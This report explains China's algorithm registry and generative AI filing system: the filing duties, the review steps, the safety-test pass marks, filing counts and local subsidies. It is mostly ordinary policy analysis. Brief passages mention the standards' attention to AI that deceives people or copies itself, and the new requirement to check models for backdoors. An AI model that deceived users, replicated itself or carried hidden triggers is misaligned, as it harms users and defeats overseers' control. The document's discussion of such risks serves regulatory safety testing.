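# China's algorithm registry and generative AI filing system in practice, 2022 to 2025

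## What is the algorithm registry, and what did its first filings reveal?

China's algorithm registry is an online system where companies record the algorithms behind their apps and websites with the national internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It opened on 1 March 2022. At first it mainly covered software that picks videos for a feed, ranks the news or matches couriers to orders. Since 2023 it has also covered software that generates text, images and sound, which now makes up most of the entries. A separate, stricter review of public generative AI services began the same year.

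The CAC, which has provincial and city offices, coordinates the supervision of algorithms and shares the work with the telecommunications, police and market regulation authorities. It asks companies to put a service on record through a filing, or *beian* (备案), and issues a number once it accepts the record. Chinese officials used such filings long before algorithms became a concern. Websites and apps in mainland China, for instance, already needed a similar record or licence to operate.

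### Who has to file, and what

The duty comes from rules that the CAC and three other authorities issued on 31 December 2021 and that took effect in March 2022 ("the 2022 Provisions"). DigiChina published them in English as *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022). The rules apply more broadly than the title suggests, covering five kinds of algorithm: personalised recommendation, ranking and selection (a trending list), search and filtering (a search engine), dispatching and decision-making (courier orders, driving routes), and generation or synthesis (automatic news writing, speech recognition).

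The core provision, Article 24, requires a provider to file within 10 working days of starting the service. The filing must include the provider's name, the form of the service, the field of application, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The provider has 10 working days to update the filing if any of this changes, and 20 to cancel it if the service closes. Officials have 30 working days to accept a complete filing, issue the number and publish it. In practice they often send papers back for correction, so the process usually takes two to three months, according to *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (2023), a note by 解 and 赵, two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun.

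Under Article 24, a company files after its service opens, which looks more like notice than permission. Chinese legal scholars disagree about what a filing is. 刘 (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, sorts them into four camps, which see it as a licence in all but name, an official confirmation, mere notification, or information-gathering with no legal effect of its own. 刘 takes the last view, partly because officials check the form of the papers and not their substance. But Pi, Li and Singh (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance*, describe the Chinese system as pre-market approval. 刘 has the better case on the wording of the 2022 Provisions, but practice has moved towards pre-market approval. Some app stores now demand a filing number before they list a new app, so for companies that need those stores, the filing is in effect a permit.

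Article 27 adds a second duty, a security assessment "according to relevant State regulations". For the first year, nobody could say with confidence which regulations this meant. 卢, 李 and colleagues (2023) asked the authorities and reported in *探析生成式 AI 系列（一）*, another Han Kun note, that this assessment was separate from the self-assessment report in the filing, and that there was not yet a channel for doing it with the regulator. They advised doing an assessment anyway and keeping the evidence. Some companies preparing to list on the stock market had submitted reports under older rules, hoping that would be enough.

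Both duties apply only to services with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilization capabilities", terms the Provisions do not define. Lawyers borrow a definition from rules that the CAC and the police ministry issued in 2018. Those rules list forums, blogs, chat rooms, public accounts, short video, live streaming and mini-programs (small apps that run inside a larger one), along with any other service that gives the public a channel for opinion or can move people to a particular action. Most online services fit this definition. 解 and 赵 advise reading it broadly, since a service may well qualify if it is open to unspecified users or lets people comment, leave messages or post. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether the duties apply to them, though the authorities can also tell a company to file.

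### The first list

The CAC published its first list, *境内互联网信息服务算法备案清单（2022年8月）* (2022), on 12 August 2022, some months into a campaign to press companies to file. The list has 30 algorithms from 24 companies. It counts each legal entity separately, so one corporate group can appear several times. Taobao, Tmall, DingTalk and the logistics firm Cainiao all belong to Alibaba, and each filed under its own name. Seventeen of the 30 algorithms are for recommendation, four for ranking, four for search or filtering, three for dispatch and two for generation.

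Each entry gives the algorithm's name and category, the company, the product, the filing number, and a sentence or so on the algorithm's purpose. The entry for Meituan, a food delivery platform, describes an algorithm that estimates when an order will arrive and matches it with a rider. Douyin, the Chinese sister app of TikTok, has one that recommends videos, articles and goods based on a user's clicks, viewing time, likes and comments. Baidu filed one that detects and handles illegal content in users' posts, so the registry includes some algorithms used for censorship as well as those that recommend content.

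The filing numbers follow a pattern. The "hot search" list on Weibo, a microblogging site, has the number 网信算备110108077222703220015号. The first six digits correspond to the place (here Haidian, a district of Beijing) and the next eight to the company, since Weibo's other filing has the same eight. The next digit gives the category: 1 for generation, 2 for recommendation, 3 for ranking, 4 for search and filtering, and 5 for dispatch. The "22" after it is apparently the year. Companies must display the number in their apps with a link to the published information, so it is the one part of the system that an ordinary user is likely to see.

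Given the legal test, the law firm Linklaters had expected the first list to contain mostly news and other content services, but instead found job recommendations, food delivery and a speech-to-text tool. The firm suggested that either companies were eager to appear compliant or provincial offices were interpreting the test broadly. *So Which Algorithms Do the Chinese Regulators Have*, a blog post from Interconnected, pointed out that the ride-hailing company Didi and the shopping sites JD and Pinduoduo were missing, though close competitors or similar services had filed. The first batch is a poor guide to who is obliged to file, because it mostly shows who filed early.

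More batches followed in October 2022, January 2023 and April 2023. By January 2023 the total was 223 algorithms. A little over half were recommendation algorithms, a third were for search or filtering, and only ten were generative.

New rules on deep synthesis, the Chinese legal term for technology that generates or alters text, images, audio or video, took effect on 10 January 2023. Article 19 extended the filing duty to providers of such services that meet the same legal test, and to "technical supporters", the firms that supply the technology to others. Zhong Lun's *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, a law firm's guide to the process, explains that a company that buys in the technology and offers it to the public must file for itself, whether or not its supplier has filed. One piece of technology can therefore produce several filings. The first deep synthesis list,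 in June 2023, had 41 algorithms. The August 2024 batch alone had 487, according to Feng's *China approves 487 deepfake algorithms*. By November 2025 generative algorithms made up nearly nine in ten of all entries.

### What the public sees and what the regulator gets

The August 2022 list contained no code. Bloomberg's report, published by Caixin as *China Peeks Behind the Curtain at Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent* (2022), added that it was unclear how much of their software the companies had shown officials in private. Interconnected took the list as proof that the regulator had "gained access to the algorithms" themselves.

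The public filings could not settle the matter, because there is so little in them. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, took Weibo's hot search as their example. According to its filing, the algorithm adds up three quantities and multiplies the sum by a fourth:

heat = (search popularity + discussion popularity + dissemination popularity) × interaction rate coefficient

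That may well be accurate, but as Sheehan and Du remark, someone who had never seen the algorithm could more or less have guessed it. How does Weibo measure each kind of popularity, and over what period? How large is the coefficient, and what moves it? There is also no term for human intervention, although Article 11 of the Provisions obliges providers to have mechanisms for manual intervention and to promote "mainstream value orientations" in places such as hot search lists. (Tencent was more candid about its news ranking, whose entry on the August list mentions "intervention strategies" outright.)

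Sheehan and Du examined the registry's user manual, which anyone could download from its home page. The manual's screenshots show fields that never appear in the public version. On one page, the company must name each open-source and self-built data set used for the model, give the source of the data, and state whether the inputs include biometric or other personal information. On another page, the company uploads its security self-assessment as a PDF. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the government gets the algorithms or the underlying code through the registry, and they say further reporting supports this.

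*What "algorithm details" Beijing asked for from Chinese tech giants*, published in the newsletter Pekingnology in August 2022, examined the same manual and concluded that the section on training data was optional. If that is right, companies could register their algorithms without disclosing the most revealing information.

The self-assessment turned out to be more substantial. In 2022 Sheehan and Du could only say that it might be anything from cursory to comprehensive. According to Zhong Lun's 2023 guide, it covers the algorithm's workflow, data, model and intervention strategies, its use in the service, an assessment of the risks and the measures against them. Pi and colleagues found seven templates, one for each type of algorithm or provider. For example, a company with a recommendation algorithm must describe how it keeps content diverse, while one with a dispatch algorithm must explain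 how it evaluates the algorithm's decisions.

The table compares the two versions of a filing, using the accounts of 卢 and colleagues and of Pi and colleagues.

| Part of the filing | What the public sees | What the regulator also receives |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Name | Business licence, identity documents of the legal representative and of the person responsible for the algorithm, a statement of how the company organises algorithm security |
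| Algorithm | Name, category, filing number, short texts on its principle, mechanism, uses and purpose | Details of data, model and strategy, risks and safeguards, the security self-assessment |
| Product | Name of the app, website or mini-program | How users reach each function, monthly active users, options for switching off personalisation, protection for minors |

Officials can seek more information outside the registry by inspecting a company. Under Article 28, the company must then provide "necessary" technical and data support, and an inspector could presumably interpret "necessary" broadly.

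Sheehan and Du doubted whether officials would understand the information they received. They cite a report of a meeting at which staff of ByteDance, Douyin's owner, "had to rely on a mix of metaphors and simplified language" to explain things to the CAC. This is only one anecdote, though it is consistent with the fact that even developers often cannot explain why a deep learning system produced a given result.

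Sheehan and Du answer their own doubt by arguing that a regulator has to start somewhere. Before the registry, officials did not know what information they lacked. Even a thin record of which influential algorithms exist helps them see the gaps and decide what to demand next time. Sheehan and Du compare this with China's early attempts to control the internet. Outsiders called those attempts futile, but the controls tightened step by step as officials gained experience.

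Later events support about half of this. The CAC built on the registry, adding the separate templates and extending it to generative AI, and it asked for more information. But Pi and colleagues, writing three years later, still regard officials' ability to verify such detailed submissions as uncertain, and they could not observe how the checking works.

The sources also disagree about whether the public can search the registry online. Pi and colleagues report that it has no web interface for searching, filtering or exploring filings. They say the CAC only releases batches of approved filings as Word documents, which researchers have to compile by hand. But 刘, who consulted the system in June 2024, writes that the public can use it to look up an algorithm's category, the responsible company and the filing number, and read about the algorithm's basic principles. China Justice Observer's *China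 Rolls Out Internet Information Service Algorithm Filing System* (2022) also mentioned access for ordinary users in the month the system opened, and Sheehan and Du reached the single-page filings through the registry's website. Probably anyone can look up an individual filing, but nobody outside the government can browse or filter the whole collection.

Pi and colleagues compare China's registry with the United Kingdom's, which is nearly the opposite. British government bodies describe their own algorithmic tools in detail in a searchable public database, but nobody reviews the entries and bodies that fail to file face no consequences. China's registry covers companies, which do face consequences for not filing, and most of the detail they submit is available only to the regulator.

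Three kinds of record now exist, and English sources often call all of them "registration". *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, the Guangzhou government's guide for companies, helps to distinguish them. An algorithm filing, described above, is the record a provider makes in the CAC's online system for an algorithm that meets the legal test. A generative AI service filing is the stricter review of a public generative AI service. The provincial office examines the documents and tests the model, and then the national CAC reviews it again. Registration (*dengji*, 登记) is the lighter local procedure for an application that calls a model that has already been through that review.

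## What must a company do to get a generative AI service approved?

On paper, a company has to do almost nothing new. The CAC and six other authorities issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023, effective 15 August. The Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. If a service meets the same legal test as in the 2022 Provisions, Article 17 requires its provider to carry out a security assessment "in accordance with relevant state provisions" and file its algorithms under the 2022 Provisions. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous author writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, notes in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that earlier rules already required essentially the same.

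The stricter draft of April 2023 required providers, under Article 6, to apply to the CAC for a security assessment before they offered a service to the public (Library of Congress, 2023). The final text limits the assessment to services that meet the legal test, and it omits the word "before". Despite this looser wording, the review became much stricter in practice than the one for recommendation algorithms.

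The CAC kept the algorithm filing and added a second procedure, the generative AI service filing. Chinese lawyers call the result a "dual filing system" (双备案制). *China Trends and Developments* (Yin, Deng et al., 2026), a survey by lawyers at Fangda Partners, gives the example of a product that combines a generative model with a search algorithm and a ranking algorithm. The two algorithms need algorithm filings, and the generative part needs the generative AI service filing. Pi and colleagues found no explicit legal basis for the offline part of the second procedure, in which officials consult with the company and test the model.

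### The review, step by step

A company usually starts with the algorithm filing, and it may need more than one. Baidu, for example, filed its ERNIE model as a service provider for its consumer app and website, and again as a technical supporter for its products for business clients. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed considered this stage easy and largely a formality. Some services don't have to go beyond it.

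A company whose service is open to the public then files with the provincial CAC office. Bit Wise heard conflicting accounts of whether the company or the office contacts the other first. *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南* (崔, 范 and colleagues), a guide that a Chinese legal team compiled around the end of 2025, says either can. The office gives the company an application form, on which the company states what the model does and for whom, whether it builds on a model that has already been filed, where the training data came from, and whose computing power the service runs on.

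Five attachments go with the form:

- The security self-assessment covers the training data, the model and the safeguards, and sets out the test results.
- The service agreement tells users what the company does with their data, how to complain and who is liable for what.
- The annotation rules instruct the people who label training data.
- The keyword list contains the terms that the service blocks.
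- The test question set contains the questions that the company used to check the model's answers and refusals.

The company also sets up test accounts for officials. In its guide, the Guangzhou government asks for some accounts with the company's content filters on and others with them off. Officials can then see how the model behaves on its own and what the filters catch.

The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If it finds problems, the company corrects the documents or retrains the model and submits again, sometimes over several rounds. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced the tests to third parties, though nobody could name them. The interviewees also disagreed about whether provincial offices ran tests at all or only forwarded the documents. 崔 and colleagues describe provincial testing in all five provinces and cities they cover, so testing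 was probably normal by late 2025, at least in the main AI centres.

Once the province is satisfied, it sends the file to the national CAC, which brings in experts, consults the industry and police authorities, and tests the model again. If the service passes, the CAC issues a number and publishes it with the names of the service and the company.

*China's AI Landscape*, Qian's analysis of more than 6,000 filings up to November 2025, puts the usual review time at two to five months for a model that a company has developed or fine-tuned. For preparation, 崔 and colleagues allow about a month for sorting and cleaning data, two for training and two for adjusting the model and its filters. A company that starts from raw data may therefore need seven to ten months in total.

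One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings and was considering limiting full reviews to high-risk models. That August, the agency's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to "optimize" the process and reduce companies' costs.

### Where the provinces differ

The sequence is the same everywhere, but provinces differ in how early they evaluate the model. In Beijing, according to 崔 and colleagues, a company phones the city's CAC office, emails a preliminary form and waits to be called in for an on-site evaluation. Only companies that pass receive the actual application form. Guangdong also holds an on-site test before it gives out the application papers, and expects two or three staff from the product, compliance and algorithm teams to attend.

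In Shanghai, a company first submits a description of the model and its technical design, and officials test the model after they receive the full application. In Zhejiang, a company first submits electronic copies of the application, a disc and a test account. Officials comment on these before accepting the stamped version.

Some offices also ask for more than the national documents specify. Guangdong's office asks for 20 test accounts, half of them without filters, and at least 200 blocked keywords for each political and discrimination risk. The national document recommends only 100 for each discrimination risk. 崔 and colleagues list not knowing about such local requirements as a common reason applications run into trouble.

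### Registration, the lighter route

A company only needs to register if its application calls a filed model through an API (a connection that lets one program use another) or by similar means. It does not have to write a security assessment report, but it still needs a form, proof of which model it uses, a user agreement, rules for blocking illegal content, a keyword list, test questions and test access for officials. The provincial office checks these materials, tests the service, reports it to the national CAC and issues a "launch number" (上线编号) instead of a filing number. Qian reports that such deployments take two to three months, so registration is not always much faster than filing.

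Whether a company needs a full filing depends on whether it has changed the model. If it fine-tunes a filed model on its own data and offers the result to the public, it needs one. 崔 and colleagues warn that companies often get this wrong. The rules also contain no exemption for beta tests that anyone can join, though some companies assume that a beta test does not count as a public service.

### What the model has to pass

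The Interim Measures do not specify what a security assessment should contain. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, provided the details on 29 February 2024 in its *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). Several companies that had to undergo the assessment helped draft the document, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and Zhipu.

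The document had no legal force of its own, but Geopolitechs' *China further clarifies security requirement for GAI service providers* predicted that companies would follow it because it was the only detailed standard for the assessment and regulators would use it too.

The company runs the tests itself or hires someone to do so. Its legal representative and the people responsible for the assessment and for its legality must sign the report. The table gives the main pass marks at the smallest permitted sample.

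| What the company tests | Smallest sample | Pass mark | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% | 285 or more refusals |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% | 15 or fewer refusals |
| Generated content | 1,000 outputs | At least 90% free of listed risks | 900 or more acceptable outputs |
| Training data, checked by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of listed risks | 3,840 or more clean items |

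Suppose a chatbot refuses 290 of the 300 questions it should refuse, five more than the minimum. Its filters are crude, so it also refuses 20 of the 300 questions it should answer, five more than the maximum allowed. The company has to loosen the filters without losing more than five of the correct refusals.

A model also has to discuss political subjects in an acceptable way rather than avoid them, because the questions that it should answer must cover China's political system, beliefs, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", among other topics.

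The company must test generated content by human review, keyword matching and a classifier (a model trained to sort content), using at least 1,000 outputs for each method. It must also run automated checks on at least a tenth of its training data, and 98% of that sample must be clean. Before collecting data from a source, it must sample the source and reject it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy".

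"Clean" and "acceptable" mean free of 31 risks, which TC260 sorts into five groups:

- Eight concern violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism or pornography, and spreading harmful falsehoods.
- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or health.
- Five are commercial violations, including infringement of intellectual property, leaks of trade secrets and unfair competition.
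- Seven concern the rights of other people, such as their health, likeness, reputation and privacy.
- Two, seriously inaccurate content and unhelpful content, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information or psychological counselling.

The test questions lean towards politics and discrimination. Each of the 17 risks in those two groups should have at least 50 questions in the bank for generated content, while each of the other risks needs at least 20. This matches what Bit Wise heard from insiders, who all expected content security to be central to the officials' own tests. TC260 also tells companies to watch for long-term dangers, including AI that deceives people, copies itself or helps to make biological weapons, but it sets no pass mark for these.

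The difficulty of the tests depends largely on the company, which writes its own questions within the required categories. A model can produce 100 unacceptable outputs in 1,000 and still pass. A company that misses a requirement may disclose this in its report, explain why, and conclude that it meets the requirements "partially". Meeting the pass marks is probably easier than passing the officials' own tests, whose questions nobody has published.

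The document also required any company building a public service on someone else's foundation model to use one that had been filed. Geopolitechs pointed out that enforcing this rule would hurt the many Chinese start-ups then using Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta.

### What changed in November 2025

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, replaced the document on 1 November 2025. *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025) keeps the same 31 risks and pass marks. The "T" in its number means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory, though Pi and colleagues regard it as the de facto benchmark for filings.

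However, only the 90% mark for generated content is still in the main text. The marks for refusals and training data are now in an appendix labelled "for reference", along with the list of risks. The appendix is also far more detailed than before. For each requirement, it sets out which records to inspect, how many to sample and what result to expect. The question banks must now cover every language the service supports and every kind of content it generates. The sample of 4,000 training items applies separately to text, images, audio and video.

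Companies must now regularly check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave) and deal with any they find. A model that runs on a user's device now also needs a local security module that reviews its output and keeps logs.

The main text no longer contains some other provisions, including the rule about filed foundation models, the security assessment of the chip supply chain, the passage on long-term dangers and the ban on training with information that China blocks. Companies still cannot freely use foreign models. 崔 and colleagues, writing after the change, count a service built on an unfiled foreign model as a compliance failure, and Yin and colleagues report that the CAC reviews products that rely on foreign services more cautiously.

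### Is it a licence?

Two scholars of China's AI policy disagree about whether companies in effect need a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang reported lawyers' observations that many AI firms now only had to register their security assessments with local CAC offices, and did not need a licence before launch. Matt Sheehan argued in a 2024 Carnegie Endowment report that regulators had made the process more like licensing by "withholding their official acceptance" until they were satisfied with the model's safety and security, which in effect lets the state decide which models the public can use.

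Bit Wise tried to settle the matter by interviewing several Chinese lawyers between April and June 2024, who had all taken AI companies through the process. They contradicted each other on details and said the procedure kept changing. But Bit Wise was certain, based on the interviews and documents, that officials get access to a public service before launch and can keep it offline until they are satisfied.

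The lawyers are few and anonymous, but the later guides describe the same sequence of tests, corrections and, finally, a filing number. Sheehan's reading therefore fits the generative AI service filing better. Zhang's fits the algorithm filing, and may also reflect how some local offices worked in the early months.

If the approval is a licence, it is an unusual one, because Article 17 refers companies to rules under which they file after launch, and officials have not published the tests they run. One lawyer told Bit Wise, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later."

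Approval covers a service, not each version of its model. Qian found that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models appear under a single entry, and that few developers refiled after an update. The standard only calls for companies to reassess the model themselves after important updates. However, Bit Wise heard of continuing contact between the CAC and companies after launch, similar to how the CAC supervises online platforms.

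How often companies fail is unknown. The CAC publishes only the services that pass, and a company that does not pass has not formally failed, since it can adjust the model and try again. Some may keep trying for a long time. In Beijing and Guangdong, a company must pass a test before it receives the application form, so a weak model may never reach the application stage.

Calculating a failure rate would require the number of companies that approached a provincial office, which the CAC does not publish. In May 2024 the Chinese technology outlet 36kr estimated that China had 305 large models, of which about 45% had been filed. The other 55% is not a failure rate, partly because some of those models may never have been meant for the public. Bit Wise points out that 60 of the 305 came from academic research institutions. If none of those 60 had been filed, about 56% of the rest had been. The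 unfiled remainder would still include models under review and models that only businesses use, as well as any that officials had sent back.

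## How many services have been filed, and what do the numbers count?

The first approvals came at the end of August 2023, two weeks after the Interim Measures took effect. Companies and unnamed sources disclosed them. According to Bloomberg's *Baidu Among First Firms to Win China Approval for AI Models* (2023), the CAC had cleared a handful of firms, including Baidu and the AI company SenseTime. Three start-ups, Baichuan, Zhipu AI and MiniMax, confirmed their approvals. The CAC did not answer a request for comment. Baidu opened Ernie Bot, its rival to ChatGPT, to the general public on 31 August, according to a company statement quoted in DW's *China* (2023).

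The size of this first batch is uncertain. Fan (2023), in *AI-powered LLMs now open to public*, lists eight organisations: the five above plus ByteDance, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Yicai Global also counted eight, at a time when Chinese developers had launched almost 80 models with more than a billion parameters. Global Times' *China approves first batch of AI language models* (2023) gives the number as 11, and the speech technology company iFlytek, which is not among the eight, told reporters that it had also completed its filing. Alibaba was still waiting for approval, but the higher figure may include other companies that had approval and did not open a service that day.

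### The official count

The CAC published its first consolidated list on 2 April 2024, giving each model's name, company, region and filing number, according to DataGuidance's *China*. Until then, outsiders relied on press tallies, which were too low. *China Approves Over 40 AI Models For Public Use in 6 Months* (Ye) cites a Chinese media count of just over 40 approvals by early 2024, but *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (Cui, 2025) reports that the CAC later put the total at 64 by December 2023.

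The later totals in the table come from Yicai Global (2024), Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The August 2025 figure is the 611 filings at 1 November reported in GMT8 Press' *State Internet Information Office* (2025), minus the 73 that were new in that period.

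| Date | Generative AI service filings so far | Source |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Cui |
| Spring 2024 | 117 | The CAC's first consolidated list |
| August 2024 | About 190 | Yicai Global |
| December 2024 | 302 | Digital Policy Alert |
| March 2025 | 346 | Xinhua |
| August 2025 | 538 | Worked out from GMT8 Press |
| December 2025 | 748 | MLex |

The Cyberspace Administration of China counts the lighter local registrations separately. There were 105 at the end of 2024 and 435 at the end of 2025. By 31 October 2026, the totals had reached 1,245 filings and 955 registrations, according to the agency's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

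These are running totals, and they apparently never go down. The CAC reported 446 new filings in 2025, and 302 plus 446 is exactly 748. Either no filed service closed that year or, more likely, closed services stay in the count. (MLex's summary dates the 748 from April 2024, but the sum only works if it includes the 64 filings from 2023.)

Growth was also uneven, with 137 of the 446 new filings in 2025 coming in November and December. That jump may reflect when officials finished processing pending applications as much as when companies built their services.

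### Why other counts are far larger

In April 2025, when the official count was 346, *Seeking the next DeepSeek*, an analysis by the research firm Trivium China, counted 3,739 generative AI tools in the CAC's records. That total combines 505 generative AI records with 3,234 deep synthesis algorithms, which go through the easier algorithm filing and are not in the official count of generative AI services. The 505 records alone are still well above the official count, probably because they include local registrations. If so, there were about 160 registrations, which fits between the 105 at the end of 2024 and the 271 that GMT8 Press' figures imply for August 2025.

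Pi and colleagues counted 5,822 entries from 3,787 entities in November 2025. About an eighth of their data set consists of recommendation, search and other non-generative algorithms. The data set seems to leave out the generative AI service filings, though they do not say so explicitly.

The arithmetic supports this reading. About 5,080 of the 5,822 entries are generative algorithms. Adding the 611 filings and 306 registrations that the CAC reported at the start of November gives about 6,000. Qian counted just over 6,000 deep synthesis and generative AI records up to the same month, excluding recommendation algorithms.

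| Count | Date | What it includes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAC | 1 November 2025 | Generative AI service filings | 611 |
| Trivium China | April 2025 | Deep synthesis algorithms and generative AI records | 3,739 |
| Pi and colleagues | November 2025 | Algorithms of every type, apparently without generative AI service filings | 5,822 |
| Qian | November 2025 | Deep synthesis algorithms and generative AI records | More than 6,000 |

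The larger totals don't measure the number of products, because one product can need several filings. For example, Trivium found three records for DeepSeek, Pi and colleagues found two, and Qian describes a single entry for the model family. All three counts are right if DeepSeek has two algorithm filings and one generative AI service filing.

The total is also not a count of original models. Trivium's data includes 971 records with "large model" in the name, but Trivium suspects that most are for lightly fine-tuned copies of models such as DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen or Meta's Llama.

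The company rankings differ even more than the totals.

| Company | Records in Trivium China, April 2025 | Entries in Pi and colleagues, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba and Ant | 66 | Not in the top five |
| Tencent | 52 | 33 |
| Baidu | 24 | 19 |
| ByteDance | 20 | 23 |
| SenseTime | 19 | 16 |
| DeepSeek | 3 | 2 |

Alibaba is first in Trivium's ranking but missing from the top of Pi and colleagues' ranking. Trivium merged subsidiaries, so its figure for Alibaba includes companies such as Cainiao and Tmall. Pi and colleagues ranked registered entities and do not mention merging any. Alibaba's absence strongly suggests that they did not, since its filings are spread over so many legal names. Tencent comes first in their ranking because it files more under its own name. Their ranking also has a later date and includes recommendation algorithms, which should have raised every company's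 figure. Most figures are lower, which also suggests that subsidiaries were not merged.

Trivium's ranking is the better one for questions about corporate power, but it is a weak measure of technical strength. NetEase, a games company that Trivium does not consider particularly innovative in AI, has 37 records, mostly because it has many apps.

### Who files

Pi and colleagues found that 76% of filers had only one entry. Trivium counted 2,353 company names in its data and guessed that merging subsidiaries would leave about 2,000 companies. Only about 650 of those had filed a tool for other businesses, which Trivium treats as a rough sign of more advanced development.

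The filings are also concentrated in a few places. Beijing had 1,060 of Trivium's records, Guangdong 735, Shanghai 616, Zhejiang 381 and Jiangsu 186, together almost 80% of the total, while Xinjiang had one. In Qian's later data, the same five accounted for over 80%. The official lists show a similar pattern for generative AI services alone. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity and Industrial* (2026) reports 201 filed models. The city called this 30% of the national total, but 201 of the CAC's year-end 748 is closer to 27%. Shanghai had 137, according to the Shanghai Science and Technology Commission.

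State-affiliated organisations account for 834 of Trivium's records, or about 22%. Trivium defined affiliation broadly, including university companies, state media and firms in which a state investment fund holds a minority stake, but it treated Huawei and ByteDance as private. It drew the information from bulk database searches and checked only a sample, so the 22% is a rough estimate. The share is higher where there are few filings. In Inner Mongolia, for example, state-owned or state-funded enterprises held three of the five records.

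These organisations mostly file specialised services. Qian found medical assistants from five public hospitals and customer service assistants from seven state-controlled banks. Trivium examined several models from large state-owned enterprises and found that many relied on technology companies. The oil company PetroChina, for example, built its Kunlun model with help from China Mobile, Huawei and iFlytek. State research institutes do more of their own development. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its affiliates had at least 30 records.

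Trivium found that 13 foreign multinationals had filed only 19 records between them, or 0.5% of the total. Most had filed a feature that supports an existing business, such as IKEA's shopping assistant or a GE Healthcare tool that answers questions about equipment manuals. Only Canva, an Australian design company, had filed a tool for other businesses.

All 19 records have numbers in the algorithm-filing format, so none of these companies had yet had a model pass the stricter review. That explains why officials could still announce "first" foreign approvals in November 2025. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's First Foreign-Invested Enterprise's Large Model Passes State Filing* (2025) reported that the Mercedes-Benz Virtual Assistant was the first model from a foreign company to be approved in the city and one of the first in the country. The assistant uses ByteDance's Skylark model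 to handle voice commands, navigation and cabin controls in the company's electric CLA. Mercedes went through a full filing, so it had presumably adapted Skylark rather than just calling it through an API.

MLex's *Tesla, Volvo in China's Shanghai roll out AI chatbots after registration* (2025) reported that Shanghai announced two foreign approvals in the same week, for Tesla's customer service chatbot and Volvo's assistant. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* calls them the first in China. Apple did not get approval for its AI features until July 2026, according to Tate's *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (2026).

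### What the counts miss

The largest gap is new versions, since few developers refile after an update. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, the start-up behind the Kimi chatbot, released several new models in 2025, but Qian found only three entries for them in the generative AI records. The leading developers filed fewer new models that year, which Qian attributes to their having already filed their main models and moved on to improving them. The lists do not record those improvements, so fewer filings do not necessarily mean that the developers slowed down.

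The counts also leave out AI that the Chinese public cannot use, such as internal company tools, systems built for a single business client, military research, and services that Chinese companies offer only abroad. Qian therefore expects business products to make up a larger share of the real market than of the records.

Qian estimates that the dates in the records are often about three months late because review takes time. For example, registrations of applications rose about three months after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and filings of new models rose about six months after the release. Qian reads this as companies rushing to use R1 or compete with it. The timing fits, since registration usually takes less time than filing and a company must finish a model before submitting it. But other causes could have produced the same increases.

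The lists can also include companies before they are widely known. DeepSeek first appeared in the algorithm batch of June 2024, seven months before most of the world heard of it, but nothing in its entry showed that it mattered more than the hundreds of others.

### Do subsidies inflate the count?

Many local governments cite the number of filed models as evidence of innovation, and some pay companies to file. Xuhui, a district of Shanghai, raised its reward from 2 million yuan to 5 million (about US$715,000) between 2023 and 2025, according to Qian. Pi and colleagues report that Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each algorithm. Dozens of cities in the five leading provinces offer one-off rewards of 500,000 to 5 million yuan per filing.

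These are large sums for a small developer. MiniMax reported spending about US$535,000 on rented computing power to train its M1 model, which is less than Xuhui's reward. Fine-tuning someone else's model usually costs far less than training one, so a reward could exceed the whole cost of the work. Qian suspects that some entries are "merely geographic arbitrage", with companies filing wherever they can get a reward.

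But moving a filing to another city to collect a subsidy doesn't add to the national total, because a company with a public service has to file it anyway. The total grows only when a subsidy leads a company to build or file something it otherwise wouldn't have. This is harder with generative AI service filings, which are stricter than algorithm filings, so Shenzhen's reward is probably easier to exploit than Xuhui's, even though it is smaller.

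How often this happens is unknown. The places that pay the most are also rich and full of AI companies, so a high count there could come from the rewards or from those conditions. A better test would compare the change in filings after a district introduced a reward with the change over the same period in similar districts that had none. Qian and Trivium compare provinces, which is too coarse for this test. The test could use algorithm filings, because their filing numbers identify the district.

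Subsidies make the count least reliable for comparing cities, which is how local governments like to use it. Even without subsidies, the count would be a weak measure of innovation, because a fine-tuned version of an already filed model counts as one, the same as DeepSeek. According to the Beijing Municipal Government, 109 of the city's 201 filed models are fine-tuned versions of this kind.

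## How have the rules been enforced?

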